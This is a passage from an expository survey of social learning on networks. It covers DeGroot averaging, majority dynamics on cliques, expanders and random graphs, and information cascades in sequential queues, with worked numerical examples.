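If the state is 1 and the star is large, about a share p of the outer people start at 1. The consensus is then close to 1/3 + 2p/3 if the centre's first vote was right, and to 2p/3 if it was wrong. The first value is always above one half, but the second is above one half only if p exceeds 3/4. If p is below 3/4, the group is right only when the centre's first vote was right, so its accuracy is p. At p = 0.6, the two values are 0.73 and 0.40. At p = 0.8, the second value is 0.53, so a large group is almost always right.

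Nadia has the best possible estimate in the second round, when her opinion is the average of all 102 signals. But in that round every outer person moves halfway towards her first opinion. When she averages their opinions in the third round, she counts her own first opinion again through 101 people, as if it were independent support. Its weight in her current opinion goes from 1 to almost 0, then to about 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8, and eventually settles near 1/3. Golub and Jackson note that averaging can be the correct Bayesian response to the first opinions, if their errors are independent and normally distributed. People go wrong by using the same rule in later rounds, when the opinions already share signals.

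The same influences apply when people copy one random neighbour at a time, possibly themselves. Mossel and Tamuz show that the probability that everyone ends up at 1 then equals the DeGroot consensus. Averaged over all possible signals, a group that copies this way is right with probability p on any network.

### Where averaging works

Golub and Jackson assume that each person starts with an estimate of an unknown number, and that the errors are independent and zero on average. They call a network wise if everyone's final opinion tends to the truth as the network grows. They prove that this happens if and only if the largest influence any one person has tends to zero.

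To see why, suppose every error has variance σ². The consensus then has variance σ² · Σsᵢ². If the largest influence is s, the sum Σsᵢ² is at least s² and at most s, so the variance vanishes exactly when s does. On a large star the sum tends to 1/9. The consensus is therefore no more precise than the average of nine independent estimates, even with a million people. (With yes-or-no signals and p above 3/4 the star still gives the right answer, because the consensus only has to fall on the correct side of one half.)

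If links are two-way and people weight everyone they see equally, a person's influence is proportional to the number of opinions they average. A network is then wise if, as it grows, the largest number of neighbours becomes negligible compared with the sum of everyone's neighbours. Sparse networks easily meet this condition if nobody has too many neighbours. On a ring of n people everyone has influence 1/n, and on a chain nobody has more than 3/(3n − 2). The condition still allows some people to have many neighbours. In a connected network of a million people, someone with 10,000 neighbours has an influence of at most about 0.3 percent.

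Averaging therefore gives the right answer on a long chain with yes-or-no signals, where some Bayesian voters almost surely stay wrong forever. The averagers make cruder inferences, but they see numbers instead of votes, so evidence can still get past two neighbours who agree.

With unequal weights, a person with few neighbours can be very influential. Golub and Jackson describe a line of people who listen mostly to the person on their left. If they give that person a weight of 3/4 and the person on their right 1/4, the leftmost person's influence tends to 2/3 as the line grows. Conversely, the centre of a star has little influence if the outer people give it much less weight than it gives them. If they each give it 0.01 and it gives them 0.99 in total, its influence is 0.01.

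Averaging also makes the royal family more likely to mislead the public. With equal weights, the five royals together have about 95 percent of the influence, however large the public is. At p = 2/3, the consensus is wrong whenever most of the royals start wrong, which happens 21 percent of the time. Bayesians, by contrast, need not be misled when the royals split three to two.

Golub and Jackson prove that two conditions together are enough for wisdom in general networks. Small groups must not receive vastly more weight from outsiders than they give back, which rules out the equal-weight star. They must also give some minimum weight to the rest of society, which rules out the line in which people listen to the person on their left.

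### Reporting probabilities

Suppose the people on the star are Bayesians again, but they announce probabilities instead of votes. If the signals are simple hints, each person first announces 0.6 or 0.4. Nadia converts the others' announcements into log-odds, adds them to her own, and in the second round announces the probability that all 102 signals support. Everyone adopts it in the third round. If 62 signals favour state 1 and 40 favour state 0, they agree on odds of about 7,500 to 1 in favour of state 1.

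Announcing probabilities would not have helped people who average. Their consensus would stay within the range 0.4 to 0.6 and exceed one half in exactly the same cases as before, so the accuracy for a large star would still be p.

If signals are independent given the state, Bayesians who agree on a probability have pooled all their signals, whatever the network. Mossel and colleagues also prove a weaker result that requires only that private beliefs be uncorrelated given the state. The probability that the group agrees on the wrong action is then at most 4D/(n + D), where D measures how noisy the signals are. This bound falls only in proportion to 1/n, whereas the error falls exponentially when signals are independent. An example shows that the bound is the best possible under the weaker assumption. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong, 2022) keeps conditional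 independence but relaxes exact agreement, and shows that people whose beliefs are merely similar have also aggregated what they know.

### What distinguishes averaging from other rules

Rather than pick a rule of thumb directly, Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2017), in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, derive rules from assumptions about how people treat their neighbours' beliefs:

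- **Imperfect recall:** people use only their neighbours' current beliefs and ignore how those beliefs came about.
- **Label neutrality:** renaming the states makes no difference.
- **Monotonicity:** if a neighbour becomes more confident of a state, so does the person.

With three or more possible states, one further assumption determines the form of the rule. If the probability a person gives to a state depends only on the neighbours' probabilities for that state, the person must use a weighted sum of those probabilities, as in DeGroot's model. If the relative likelihood of two states depends only on what the neighbours believe about those two, the person must use a weighted sum of log-odds, which Molavi and colleagues call log-linear learning.

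For example, suppose one neighbour gives three states probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Averaging makes the first state 2.3 times as likely as the second. But if both neighbours rule out the third state before the averaging, the ratio is 1.7. The log-linear rule with equal weights gives a ratio of √3, or about 1.73, in both cases.

These assumptions leave the weights open. If each person's weights add up to 1, log-linear learning on the star is averaging applied to log-odds, and the centre's influence again tends to 1/3. But suppose people add up all the log-odds they see, including their own, as if every source were independent, a rule Molavi and colleagues attribute to Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin. On a star with m outer people, the centre's signal then counts only √m times as much as each outer person's, so the outer people together outweigh it if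 m is large. In Nadia's group the final decision is right about 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent under averaging. However, everyone counts the same evidence again in every round and eventually becomes certain, even in the 6 percent of cases where they are wrong.

Molavi and colleagues' learning results concern people who also receive new signals in every round. If each person's weights stay fixed and add up to 1, everyone on a strongly connected network learns the truth under both rules, as long as the signals together can distinguish the states. This includes the star, because no single early signal matters in the long run. Under log-linear learning, influence affects only how fast the group learns. When all signals are equally informative, the centre of a large star with equal weights contributes about a third of that speed.

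The sum of the weights is crucial. In a broader class of rules that includes both of these, overweighting existing beliefs makes early signals count for too much, so people may become certain of something false. If people underweight their existing beliefs, they never become certain.

### When most people start with no opinion

In DeGroot's model, everyone starts with an opinion, but many people first hear of a new product or loan scheme from somebody else. In *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021), only a few people, called seeds, start with signals. Everyone else stays silent until a neighbour has an opinion, and people average only the opinions that exist.

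On a star, the consensus can be more accurate when only some people, the seeds, start with a signal. Suppose 100 of a million outer people are seeds and the centre is not. The centre's first opinion is the average of the 100 signals, which it passes on to everyone else. The final consensus gives each seed equal weight, so it is as precise as 100 independent estimates. If everyone had started with a signal, it would have been only as precise as nine independent estimates.

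The result is very different if the centre is a seed. If it is one of ten seeds, nearly all the outer people adopt its opinion before they hear any other. Its signal then gets 70 percent of the weight, and the ten signals together are worth only two. This rarely happens when seeds are chosen at random, because the centre is just one person among many.

Banerjee and colleagues show that a seed's influence depends roughly on how many people hear from it first, with well-connected people counting for more. A seed can therefore dominate a network even if nobody has more than three neighbours. In one of their examples, a branching tree sits inside a huge ring, and evenly spaced spokes connect the tree's outermost members to the ring. If the tree has 20 levels of branching, neighbouring spokes are about 3,300 steps apart on the ring, but crossing the tree takes only about 40. If a few seeds are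 chosen at random, the one nearest a spoke will usually spread its opinion through the tree and out along the other spokes before any other seed's opinion reaches a spoke. As the network grows, this seed's share of the influence tends to 1. The same network would have been wise if everyone had started with a signal.

Real networks seem to be less extreme than the star. Banerjee and colleagues simulated their rule on the advice networks of 75 villages in Karnataka, India, averaging 216 households each. With 2 to 30 random seeds, the consensus was as precise as if 22.4 percent of the signals had been lost. When they drew 20 seeds from only three parts of a village, the loss rose to 34.4 percent, because seeds surrounded by other seeds have few uninformed people to tell.

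## Local majority voting on clustered and random networks

On a star network, majority dynamics can leave the final count no more reliable than a single vote, because the outer people see only the person at the centre. A few well-connected people can also make the count less reliable even when everyone else has other neighbours to consult.

### Three people and many cliques

Mossel and colleagues give an example in their paper on majority dynamics, using a network with a small core and many cliques. Suppose p = 2/3. Three core people are each linked to everyone outside the core. Everyone else is in a clique of four, with no links between cliques. Clique members count their own votes, so all four adopt the majority of the same seven votes, four from the clique and three from the core.

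From the second round on, the members of a clique therefore agree. They then hold four of the seven votes they count, so they never change again, whatever the core does. The outcome depends on how many core people start wrong:

| Core people who start wrong | Probability | Wrong members needed to turn a clique | Cliques that end up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/27 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 12/27 | 3 | 11.1% |
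| 2 | 6/27 | 2 | 40.7% |
| 3 | 1/27 | 1 | 80.2% |

If all three core people start wrong, one wrong member is enough to turn a clique, and 65 out of 81 cliques have at least one. The final count is then almost surely wrong in a large population. (The paper's formula leaves out one of the four members, which would give 70 percent, but the conclusion is the same.)

The core people correct their mistake in the second round because they see the first votes of all the cliques, two thirds of which are right. By then the cliques have settled on the wrong answer, so the core switches back to it in the third round.

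In a large population, the final count fails with probability close to 1/27, whereas a count of the first votes would almost never fail. Yet discussion raises each clique member's chance of being right from 0.667 to 0.827, the accuracy of a majority of seven. The count gets worse because everyone has used the same three core votes, so their errors are no longer independent.

Berger (2018) proves in *Dynamic Monopolies of Constant Size* that there are arbitrarily large networks in which, if a particular group of eighteen people all start with the same vote, everyone ends up with it, even if all the others started with the opposite one. At p = 2/3, the chance that all eighteen start with the wrong vote is only about one in 390 million, but it doesn't shrink as the population grows.

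### When many people share every position

The final count stays accurate if every social type has many members, meaning that each person could swap places with many others without changing the pattern of links. The network of cliques doesn't meet this condition, because its core is a type with only three members.

Let m be the number of people in the smallest type, and let δ = 2p − 1, which is the expected lead of the correct answer as a share of the first votes. Mossel and colleagues prove that after any number of rounds of majority dynamics,

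P(final count is right) ≥ 1 − A · m^(−Bδ/log(1/δ)),

where A and B are positive constants that are the same for every network.

Large types are sufficient but not necessary for the final count to be almost surely right. On a chain, people can swap places only with their mirror images, so no type has more than two members. The final count on a long chain is still almost surely right, for the same reason as on a ring.

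The n first votes determine the final verdict, so the proof treats the verdict as a function of them. Let F(p) be the probability that the verdict is right. A person's influence is the probability that changing their first vote alone would change the verdict. By Russo's formula, the slope of F equals the sum of everyone's influences. For example, in a simple majority vote among three people with p = 0.6, each vote is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 0.48. The slope is 3 × 0.48 = 1.44, so raising p to 0.61 raises the group's accuracy by about 0.014.

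At p = ½ the verdict is right half the time, so F = ½. For F to be close to 1 at a slightly higher p, it must rise steeply, which requires a large total influence.

- Someone has influence greater than (log m)/m. Everyone of the same type has the same influence, and there are at least m of them, so the total exceeds log m.
- Nobody has that much influence. A theorem by Gil Kalai and Elchanan Mossel, which extends earlier work by Michel Talagrand, implies that many small influences must add up to at least c · log m · (1 − F), where c depends on δ but not on the network.

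In both cases the slope is at least of the order of log m · (1 − F). The probability of error, 1 − F, therefore shrinks exponentially as p rises above one half, and faster when m is larger. Accuracy jumps from one half to nearly 1 within a narrow range of p, which mathematicians call a sharp threshold. The network of cliques has no such jump because only three people have much influence.

The same proof works for other ways of updating and other final elections, as long as they are fair and monotone. Fair means that swapping the names of the two options swaps the verdict. Monotone means that extra first votes for an option never hurt it. People may give some friends more weight than others, or change their minds only when all their friends disagree, and the final election could use an electoral college.

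Fairness puts the threshold at one half. If a group needed a two-thirds majority to choose 1, the threshold for a direct vote would be at p = 2/3. With p = 0.6, a large group would almost surely reject 1 even when it was correct. Without monotonicity, better first votes can make the verdict worse. For example, if everyone on a large complete network adopted the minority opinion, the final count would almost surely be wrong, even though this rule treats both options alike.

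Bayesian updating can violate both conditions. In the hiring example, a committee of Bayesians rejects a candidate whom 60 percent of its members first voted to hire, so it doesn't treat the two options alike. Stronger evidence for 1 can also change a Bayesian group's agreement from 1 to 0.

Under fair and monotone rules, nobody's accuracy falls below p. Mossel and colleagues prove this by applying the slope argument to one person's later vote instead of the group's verdict. The accuracy of that vote is one half at p = ½, and wherever it equals p, its slope is at least 1, so it can't drop below p as p increases. The expected share of the population that is right is therefore at least p in every round. If all types are large, the actual share is almost surely not much lower than p, and on a ring it ends up higher than p.

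### When everyone becomes right

Even when the final majority is correct, a minority can stay wrong permanently. If all three core people start right, about one clique in 81 still starts with four wrong votes and never changes. Such groups also occur on the square grid. If people keep their votes when their neighbours are tied, any two-by-two block of people who agree never changes its votes, because each person has two of their four neighbours inside the block. On a grid of a million people with p = 0.6, about 25,600 such blocks start out wrong. Bayesians with smooth signals would almost surely all learn the truth on the same grid.

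Everyone can reach the right answer only if the network has no small group whose links mostly stay inside it. Expanders are networks with this property. A network in which everyone has d neighbours can be represented by a matrix with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. The matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it scales certain lists of numbers without otherwise changing them. The largest eigenvalue is d, and the network is a λ-expander if no other eigenvalue exceeds λ in absolute value.

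If links were spread evenly, two separate groups of a and b people would have dab/n links between them. In a λ-expander, the actual number differs from this by at most λ√(ab), so when λ is small, every group has about as many links to the rest of the population as its size suggests.

Mossel and colleagues prove that everyone ends up right under majority dynamics if

- λ/d is at most 3/16, and
- in some round, the right side leads by at least a share 4λ/d of the population.

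A person votes wrongly in the next round only if more than half of their neighbours vote wrongly now. Because links are spread evenly, only a few people can have that many wrong neighbours when the wrong side is small enough. If the correct side has the required lead, at most one eighth of the population votes wrongly in the next round and in every later round.

The proof must still rule out a small permanent minority. Eric Goles and Jorge Olivos proved that majority dynamics on any finite network eventually settle into a fixed pattern or alternate between two patterns. At most a quarter of the population can therefore be wrong forever or in every other round. If this group had any members, most of their links would lead outside it, so most of at least one member's neighbours would always be right. That member would then always be right too, which is a contradiction.

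The required lead is large, but one round of voting can produce it. In a random network where everyone has 121 neighbours, λ/d is typically about 0.18, so the correct side needs a lead of 72 percentage points (86 percent to 14). At p = 0.6, the correct side leads by only 20 points in the first round. But a majority of 121 such votes is correct with probability 0.988, so the lead in the second round is about 98 points. More generally, p must exceed one half by an amount of order 1/√d, which is enough for a majority of d votes to be clearly better than a coin toss.

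Gärtner and Zehmakan (2017), in *Majority Model on Random Regular Graphs*, study random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, d. They show that if d is at least a constant times 1/(p − ½)², everyone is almost surely right within a number of rounds of the order of log log n. Once few people are wrong, hardly anyone has a majority of wrong neighbours, so the wrong share falls faster in each round. Unlike in Berger's networks, no group smaller than some fixed share of the population can take over. Gärtner and Zehmakan expect fast learning for any d of at least 3, but they don't know whether expansion is the property that determines when majority voting works.

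### How small a lead can win on a random network

In an Erdős–Rényi random graph, each pair of people is linked independently with the same probability. If there are n people with k neighbours on average, this probability is about k/n.

When k is below ln n, which is 13.8 for a million people, the network almost surely contains people who have no neighbours and never change their votes. With k = 10, about 45 in a million would have none. Above this threshold, Tran and Vu (2023) prove in *The "Power of Few" Phenomenon* that everyone almost surely ends up right if p exceeds one half by much more than 1/k. Because k must then grow with n, any fixed p above one half is enough in a large network. A similar result holds if people are active only some of the time.

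Most research on these networks asks about much smaller leads. If half of all pairs are linked, a lead of a single first vote wins everyone over with probability 0.79 in a very large population. A lead of two votes wins with probability 0.94, and a lead of three with probability 0.99. These figures come from a formula by Sah and Sawhney (2021), in *Majority Dynamics*. With link probability r and a lead of L votes, the leading side wins with probability close to

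Φ(L · √(2r/(π(1 − r)))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

A one-vote lead raises each person's chance of seeing a majority for the leading side by only an order of 1/√n. But this applies to all n people, so the expected lead in the second round is on the order of √n, which is as large as the typical chance variation.

In sparser networks, each round multiplies a small lead by a factor of order √k. Once the lead is a sizeable share of the population, the minority shrinks by a factor of order k per round. The initial lead must be at least of order √(n/k) to outweigh chance in the second round. Tran and Vu conjecture that a lead of this order is also enough above the threshold of ln n neighbours, but the proofs for sparse networks require a larger one.

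Tran and Vu analyse one round of revision in detail and then show that the leading side must win. *A new density limit for unanimity in majority dynamics on random graphs* (Kim and Tran, 2022) and *A New Bound in Majority Dynamics on Random Graphs* (Jaffe, 2025) analyse two rounds, which allows a smaller starting lead. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| | Sufficient lead | A million people with 100 neighbours each |
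|---|---|---|
| Tran and Vu | n/k | 10,000 |
| Kim and Tran, Jaffe | n/k^(3/2) | 1,000 |
| Conjecture | √(n/k) | 100 |

Later rounds are hard to analyse because votes and links are no longer independent. Your neighbour's second vote depends partly on your first vote.

If the first votes of n people are fair coin tosses, one side typically leads by about √n votes, or 1,000 in a population of a million. Itai Benjamini and colleagues proved that if k is at least of the order of √n, the probability that everyone ends up agreeing is at least 0.4. Later papers raised the probability to nearly 1 and reduced the required k, first to about n^(2/5) and then to n^(1/3). *Majority Dynamics on Sparse Random Graphs* (Goel and Sah, 2026) reduced it to n^ε for any fixed ε above zero, with a proof checked by computer.

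The method follows the votes through as many rounds as necessary. After t rounds, it sorts people by their full voting history, which gives 2ᵗ classes, and reveals only how many neighbours each person has in each class. These counts determine the next vote and leave the rest of the network random. The lead grows from about √n to a sizeable share of n in roughly ln n/ln k rounds. If k = n^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million people, this takes about four rounds. The theorem guarantees that, in a large enough network, everyone almost surely agrees after ten rounds.

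The result also holds when voters are competent rather than choosing at random. If their competence is only ½ + 1/√n, the majority of first votes is right with probability 0.977, as noted earlier. On these random networks, everyone almost surely adopts that majority's choice, although each person sees only a tiny part of the population.

Goel and Sah's theorem doesn't cover networks where k grows more slowly than every power of n, such as (ln n)². Benjamini and colleagues conjectured that nearly everyone will agree as long as k grows without limit. The sides can also start exactly tied by chance, a case Tran and Vu simulated with 10,000 people. With about nine neighbours each, the votes usually ended up alternating forever between two nearly even patterns, but with more than about fourteen this was rare.

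### Recovering the truth from the final votes

When the final majority is wrong, an observer who knows the network and p may still be able to infer the right answer from the votes. In a large network of cliques with p = 2/3, the share of people who end up right is close to 98.8, 88.9, 59.3 or 19.8 percent, depending on the core. If 80.2 percent vote 1, the observer can conclude that the state is 0, because none of the possible shares for state 1 is close to that number. A smaller majority of 59.3 percent for 1 would mean that the state is 1.

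When the eighteen decisive people on Berger's networks initially agree, everyone's final vote matches theirs. Tamuz and Tessler (2018) point out in *Majority Dynamics and the Retention of Information* that any method of recovering the state from the final votes must therefore fail with probability at least (1 − p)¹⁸.

The number of neighbours in Berger's networks increases with the population. Tamuz and Tessler conjecture that if this number stays below a fixed limit, the final votes of a large population almost surely reveal the state. They prove versions of this for networks where nobody counts more than d votes and the number of people r steps away grows, roughly speaking, more slowly than ((d + 1)/(d − 1))ʳ. The square grid meets this condition, but an infinite tree where everyone has at least three neighbours doesn't.

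On slow-growing networks, there is a limit to how many times anyone can change their vote. For example, if people on an infinite grid also count their own votes, Tamuz and Tessler's bound implies that a person's vote can differ from their vote two rounds earlier at most 187 times, whatever the first votes were. They also show that once everyone within a certain distance of a person agrees with them, that person never changes their vote again, whatever happens further away.

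On the infinite grid, and on any other slow-growing infinite network with finitely many social types, the final votes reveal the state with probability 1 whenever p is above one half. For less regular networks, the proof requires a higher p. Tamuz and Tessler also prove that no finite group can dictate the outcome on an infinite network where everyone has finitely many neighbours. They don't know whether majority voting destroys the information about the state on any infinite network.

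### Speaking one at a time

In all these results, everyone's first vote follows their own signal, so a central count of the first votes could find the answer. This is no longer true if people speak one at a time in random order, as in the model from *Reaching Consensus via non-Bayesian Asynchronous Learning in Social Networks* described for the star. People may revise their announcements when they speak again, but they use their own signals only if their neighbours are silent or tied, so more links can keep some signals from ever becoming public.

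The paper proves that everyone on a large network almost surely ends up right if the number of neighbours each person has stays below a fixed limit and the network is a good enough expander. A network where everyone has d neighbours is a good enough expander if λ/d is at most (p − ½)/6.

The proof has two stages. In the first, everyone has few neighbours, so few pairs of people are influenced by the same signals, and most pairs of announcements are independent. Each announcement is right with probability at least p, so a clear majority is almost surely right once most people have spoken. In the second stage, because of the network's expansion, the people who would switch to the right answer together have at least twice as many links as those who would switch away from it, so the majority grows until it includes everyone.

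The two requirements are hard to meet together in a population of realistic size. At p = 0.6, λ/d must be at most 1/60. In a random network, this requires each person to have about 14,400 neighbours, and the population must be vastly larger. The guaranteed upper bound on the error falls only in proportion to 1/(ln ln n)², and ln ln n is about 3 for a billion people.

A low average number of neighbours doesn't ensure a correct majority. The paper describes networks with a constant average and a large clique, in which the probability of a wrong majority doesn't vanish as the population grows. It conjectures that a fixed limit on each person's number of neighbours is enough for a correct majority even without expansion, and that strong expansion alone is enough for everyone to agree, though perhaps on the wrong answer.

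## The queue, where each person sees all earlier choices

When people speak one at a time and follow a crude majority rule, some signals never become public. Careful reasoning doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Bayesians stand in a queue and each votes once, after seeing the votes of everyone ahead. People far back see many more votes than anyone on a grid, but they can all be wrong, however long the queue is.

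Two papers introduced this model independently in the same year. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) gives an example with two restaurants, A and B. A hundred people each start out thinking A is 51 percent likely to be better, and each also has a private signal, all equally accurate. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so the second person relies on the initial 51 percent and goes to A too. The third person learns nothing from this, because the second would have chosen A with either signal. The third is therefore in the same position as the second, and so is everyone after that. All hundred people go to A, although their signals together make it practically certain that B is better.

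If the second person had gone to B, the third and everyone after would have done the same. Banerjee calls the harm that the second person's choice does to later people a herd externality. If signals are right two thirds of the time, a long queue settles on the wrong restaurant 43 percent of the time when B is better but only 14 percent when A is, because people start with a slight preference for A.

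An information cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own signal. For example, a referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a paper may reject it too, whatever their own opinion of it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) gave the phenomenon its usual name in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

### The first four people

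*How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) describes a classroom version with no initial preference. An urn holds three balls, either two blue and one yellow or two yellow and one blue. Students come up one at a time, draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which colour they think is in the majority. Each draw matches the majority colour with probability 2/3, and students whose evidence is balanced follow their own draw.

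- Omar goes first and announces the colour he drew. Suppose it is blue.
- Paula can infer Omar's draw. If she also drew blue, she says blue. If she drew yellow, her evidence is balanced and she says yellow. Her vote reveals her draw in both cases.
- Quentin says blue if Omar and Paula both did. Their draws give odds of 4 to 1 for blue, and a yellow draw of his own would only reduce them to 2 to 1. If Omar and Paula disagreed, their draws cancel and he follows his own.
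- Rosa learns nothing from Quentin's vote if he was bound to say blue, so she says blue too. If Omar and Paula disagreed, Quentin's vote reveals his draw, and Rosa is in the position Paula was in.

A lead of two votes therefore starts a cascade, and after that nobody's draw affects their vote. To find the probability that the cascade is wrong, take the students in pairs. Both members of a pair are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². Otherwise they cancel each other out, and the next pair starts afresh. So

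P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²),

which is (1/9)/(5/9) = 0.2 when p = 2/3. On average, only 3.6 students vote according to their draws before the cascade starts. After ten students, the chance that it has started is already 98 percent.

Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that people with balanced evidence toss a coin. This raises the probability of a wrong cascade from 0.2 to 0.286, because Paula may then say blue even though she drew yellow, and Quentin will still copy her.

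### The same people voting at once

If all the students announced their draws before hearing anyone else, Condorcet's theorem would apply to the majority. The table compares the majority's error with that of the last person in a queue of the same length.

| People | Last person in the queue is wrong | Majority of simultaneous votes is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.259 | 0.259 |
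| 5 | 0.226 | 0.210 |
| 7 | 0.212 | 0.173 |
| 11 | 0.202 | 0.122 |
| 101 | 0.200 | 0.0003 |

Seven people voting at the same time are more reliable than the last person in a queue of any length. The majority of a long queue's votes is no more reliable than the last person's vote, since almost everyone votes with the cascade. An observer who knows the network can't correct a wrong majority either, unlike on the star or the network of cliques, because the votes reveal only the few draws that came before the cascade.

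The order of the draws can decide the outcome. If the first four draws are blue, blue, yellow, yellow, everyone from the third student on says blue, but if the same draws come in the opposite order, they all say yellow.

### Why a long cascade is easy to break

A thousand more blue votes would leave the odds at 4 to 1, because everyone knows that the later students are only copying. If the teacher then drew a yellow ball in front of the class, the odds would fall to 2 to 1. The next student to draw yellow would have balanced evidence and say yellow. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fashions that look firmly established can change suddenly.

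Better information can also make a queue less accurate. If Omar's signal is right with probability 0.68 instead of 0.667, Paula should copy him even when her own draw contradicts his. Everyone after her also copies him, so the accuracy of people far back falls from 0.80 to 0.68. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* notes that, according to the Talmud, judges on the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from least to most senior, which prevented the most senior from starting a cascade.

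Extra options don't always help. Suppose p = 0.7, and people can guess 0, ½ or 1 and lose the square of the distance between their guess and the truth. The first person expects to lose 0.3 by following their signal and 0.25 by guessing ½, so they guess ½ whatever their signal. Their guess reveals nothing, so everyone after them does the same. With very many options, though, guesses come close to revealing people's beliefs, and the queue ends up near the truth.

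A few people who ignore earlier choices and announce their own draws can make everyone else more accurate. In a wrong cascade, two thirds of the students who do this will contradict the cascade, compared with one third in a correct one. Later students can learn from how often this happens, even if they don't know who is ignoring the queue. Peres and colleagues show that the error can then fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is a person's place in the queue, but no faster. For the urn, it is close to optimal if person t ignores the queue with probability about 35/t, which gives an error of roughly 11.6/t. In a queue of a million, only about 400 people would ignore earlier choices.

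### The outside observer

Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, analysed queues with signals of any strength. With two states and shared preferences, people eventually learn the truth if private beliefs are unbounded, but may fail to if they are bounded.

Mossel and Tamuz prove this by imagining an outside observer who sees every vote but has no signal. Let R be the observer's log-odds for state 1, and r the log-odds from the next person's private signal. The next person knows everything the observer knows and also has the signal, so their log-odds are

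R + r,

and they vote 1 if this sum is positive. The observer can then do no better than copy that vote, since the person had more information.

The observer's belief is a martingale, as Emma's was on the two-way networks, so it approaches a limit. The queue learns if that limit is always certainty.

**Bounded beliefs.** Suppose r always lies between −M and M. Once R is above M, the next person votes 1 whatever their signal. The observer learns nothing from that vote, so R stays where it is forever. A vote for 1 can raise R only if R was at most M beforehand, and it can't add more than M, the strength of the strongest possible signal. R therefore never exceeds 2M and, by the same argument, never falls below −2M. The long-run probability of error is at least

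1/(1 + e^(2M)).

For the urn, e^M is 2, so this lower bound is 1/5, exactly the error found above.

Bounded signals do not always lead to a cascade, although Mossel and Tamuz write that they do. In an example from Smith and Sørensen, the signal s is a number between 0 and 1, spread evenly if the state is 0 and with density ½ + s if the state is 1. Suppose the state is 0 but the first votes are all for 1. The chance that the next person votes 0 is 30 percent after one such vote, 20 percent after two and 13 percent after three. This chance never reaches zero, but it eventually shrinks by about a quarter with each vote, fast enough that there may never be a dissenter. The observer's odds for state 1 approach 2 to 1 without reaching them, which economists call a limit cascade. When such a queue settles on 1, it is wrong a third of the time.

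**Unbounded beliefs.** The observer's belief approaches certainty about the true state. If it instead approached a limit short of certainty, such as 0.8, some signals would still be strong enough to overturn it. Each new vote would then depend on the voter's signal, and the probability of a vote for 1 would differ between the two states by a roughly constant amount. An endless series of such votes would make the observer certain, which is a contradiction. The observer can't become certain of the wrong state, because when a Bayesian gives a state a probability of one in a thousand, that state is true one time in a thousand.

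The votes must also settle. If the state is 1, the observer's belief eventually stays above one half. Since the observer always favours the latest vote, every vote from then on must be 1, even though any one of these people could have received a signal strong enough to make them dissent.

A single dissenter can therefore also reverse the observer's opinion. Suppose interviewers with the normally distributed impressions from the hiring example vote in a queue, and the first thousand all vote to reject. The odds are then about 4,700 to 1 that the candidate is bad. If the next interviewer votes to hire, their own evidence must outweigh those odds, so the observer should think the candidate is probably good. In *Observational Learning and Herd Behavior*, Wolitzky (2022) points out that this reversal happens only if everyone takes the unexpected vote as a sign of expertise and not as a mistake.

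### Why repeated voting can do better

People in large two-way networks almost surely learn the truth from repeated votes, even if their private beliefs are smooth and always lie between 0.45 and 0.55. But in a queue with the same signals, the long-run error is at least 40 percent, by the lower bound above.

In a queue, information passes only from earlier people to later ones, so Omar never learns from Rosa, who is behind him, and couldn't change his vote if he did. Anyone can copy the person ahead, so each person is at least as likely to be right as the one before, but Omar is still right only two thirds of the time. On a two-way network, he could later copy a better-informed neighbour.

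Letting the students vote again in the same order would not help, because everyone would still know only the draws made before the cascade, and those would still outweigh any single draw. In the models of repeated voting, everyone casts a first vote before seeing anyone else's, so every signal can affect at least one vote. People who vote only once can also do better if some of them see only a few of the earlier votes.

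### How slowly the truth emerges

Even when beliefs are unbounded, learning can be extremely slow. If the interviewers in a queue could see one another's impressions, each impression would add 2 to the log-odds for the truth on average, so ten would typically give odds of about 500 million to 1. When they see only votes, ten correct votes in a row give odds of about 90 to 1, a hundred give 900 to 1 and a thousand give 4,700 to 1. As the odds rise, almost everyone would vote with those before them whichever state is true, so another matching vote adds very little evidence.

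Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, prove that with these impressions the log-odds eventually grow like

2√2 · √(ln t),

where t is the number of votes. With visible impressions they would grow in proportion to t. For any distribution of signals, learning from votes is slower than learning from the signals themselves, although some distributions come arbitrarily close.

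The interviewers' last wrong vote always comes after a finite number of people, but the average of this number is infinite because very long runs of identical votes, though rare, are not rare enough. If very strong signals are more common, people break such runs sooner. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues show that the average is finite if the probability of a signal with log-odds beyond x falls only as a power of x. This disproved Sørensen's conjecture that the average is always infinite.

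Dinah Rosenberg and Nicolas Vieille found a related condition for the time until the first correct vote. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, its average in state 1 is finite exactly when

∫ dq/P(private belief > q)

is finite, with q running from 0 to 1 and the probability calculated in state 1. The integral is infinite if signals that strongly favour the truth are too rare.

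In practice, it may be impossible to tell very slow learning from none. The survey also notes that no data could distinguish signals that are extremely strong but extremely rare from signals with a strict upper limit on their strength. This distinction stops mattering if signals cost even a little to acquire, because once the earlier votes are convincing enough, another signal is so unlikely to change anyone's choice that people stop buying signals and learning stops.

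Smith and Sørensen's condition also depends on people wanting the same thing. If people have different preferences that others can't see, others can't tell whether a vote reflects taste or evidence. Smith and Sørensen show that the observer's belief can then settle at a point where the earlier votes don't decide the question for anyone, and people with the same preferences split between the two options forever. With more than two states, according to *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, whether people learn depends on their preferences and signals together.

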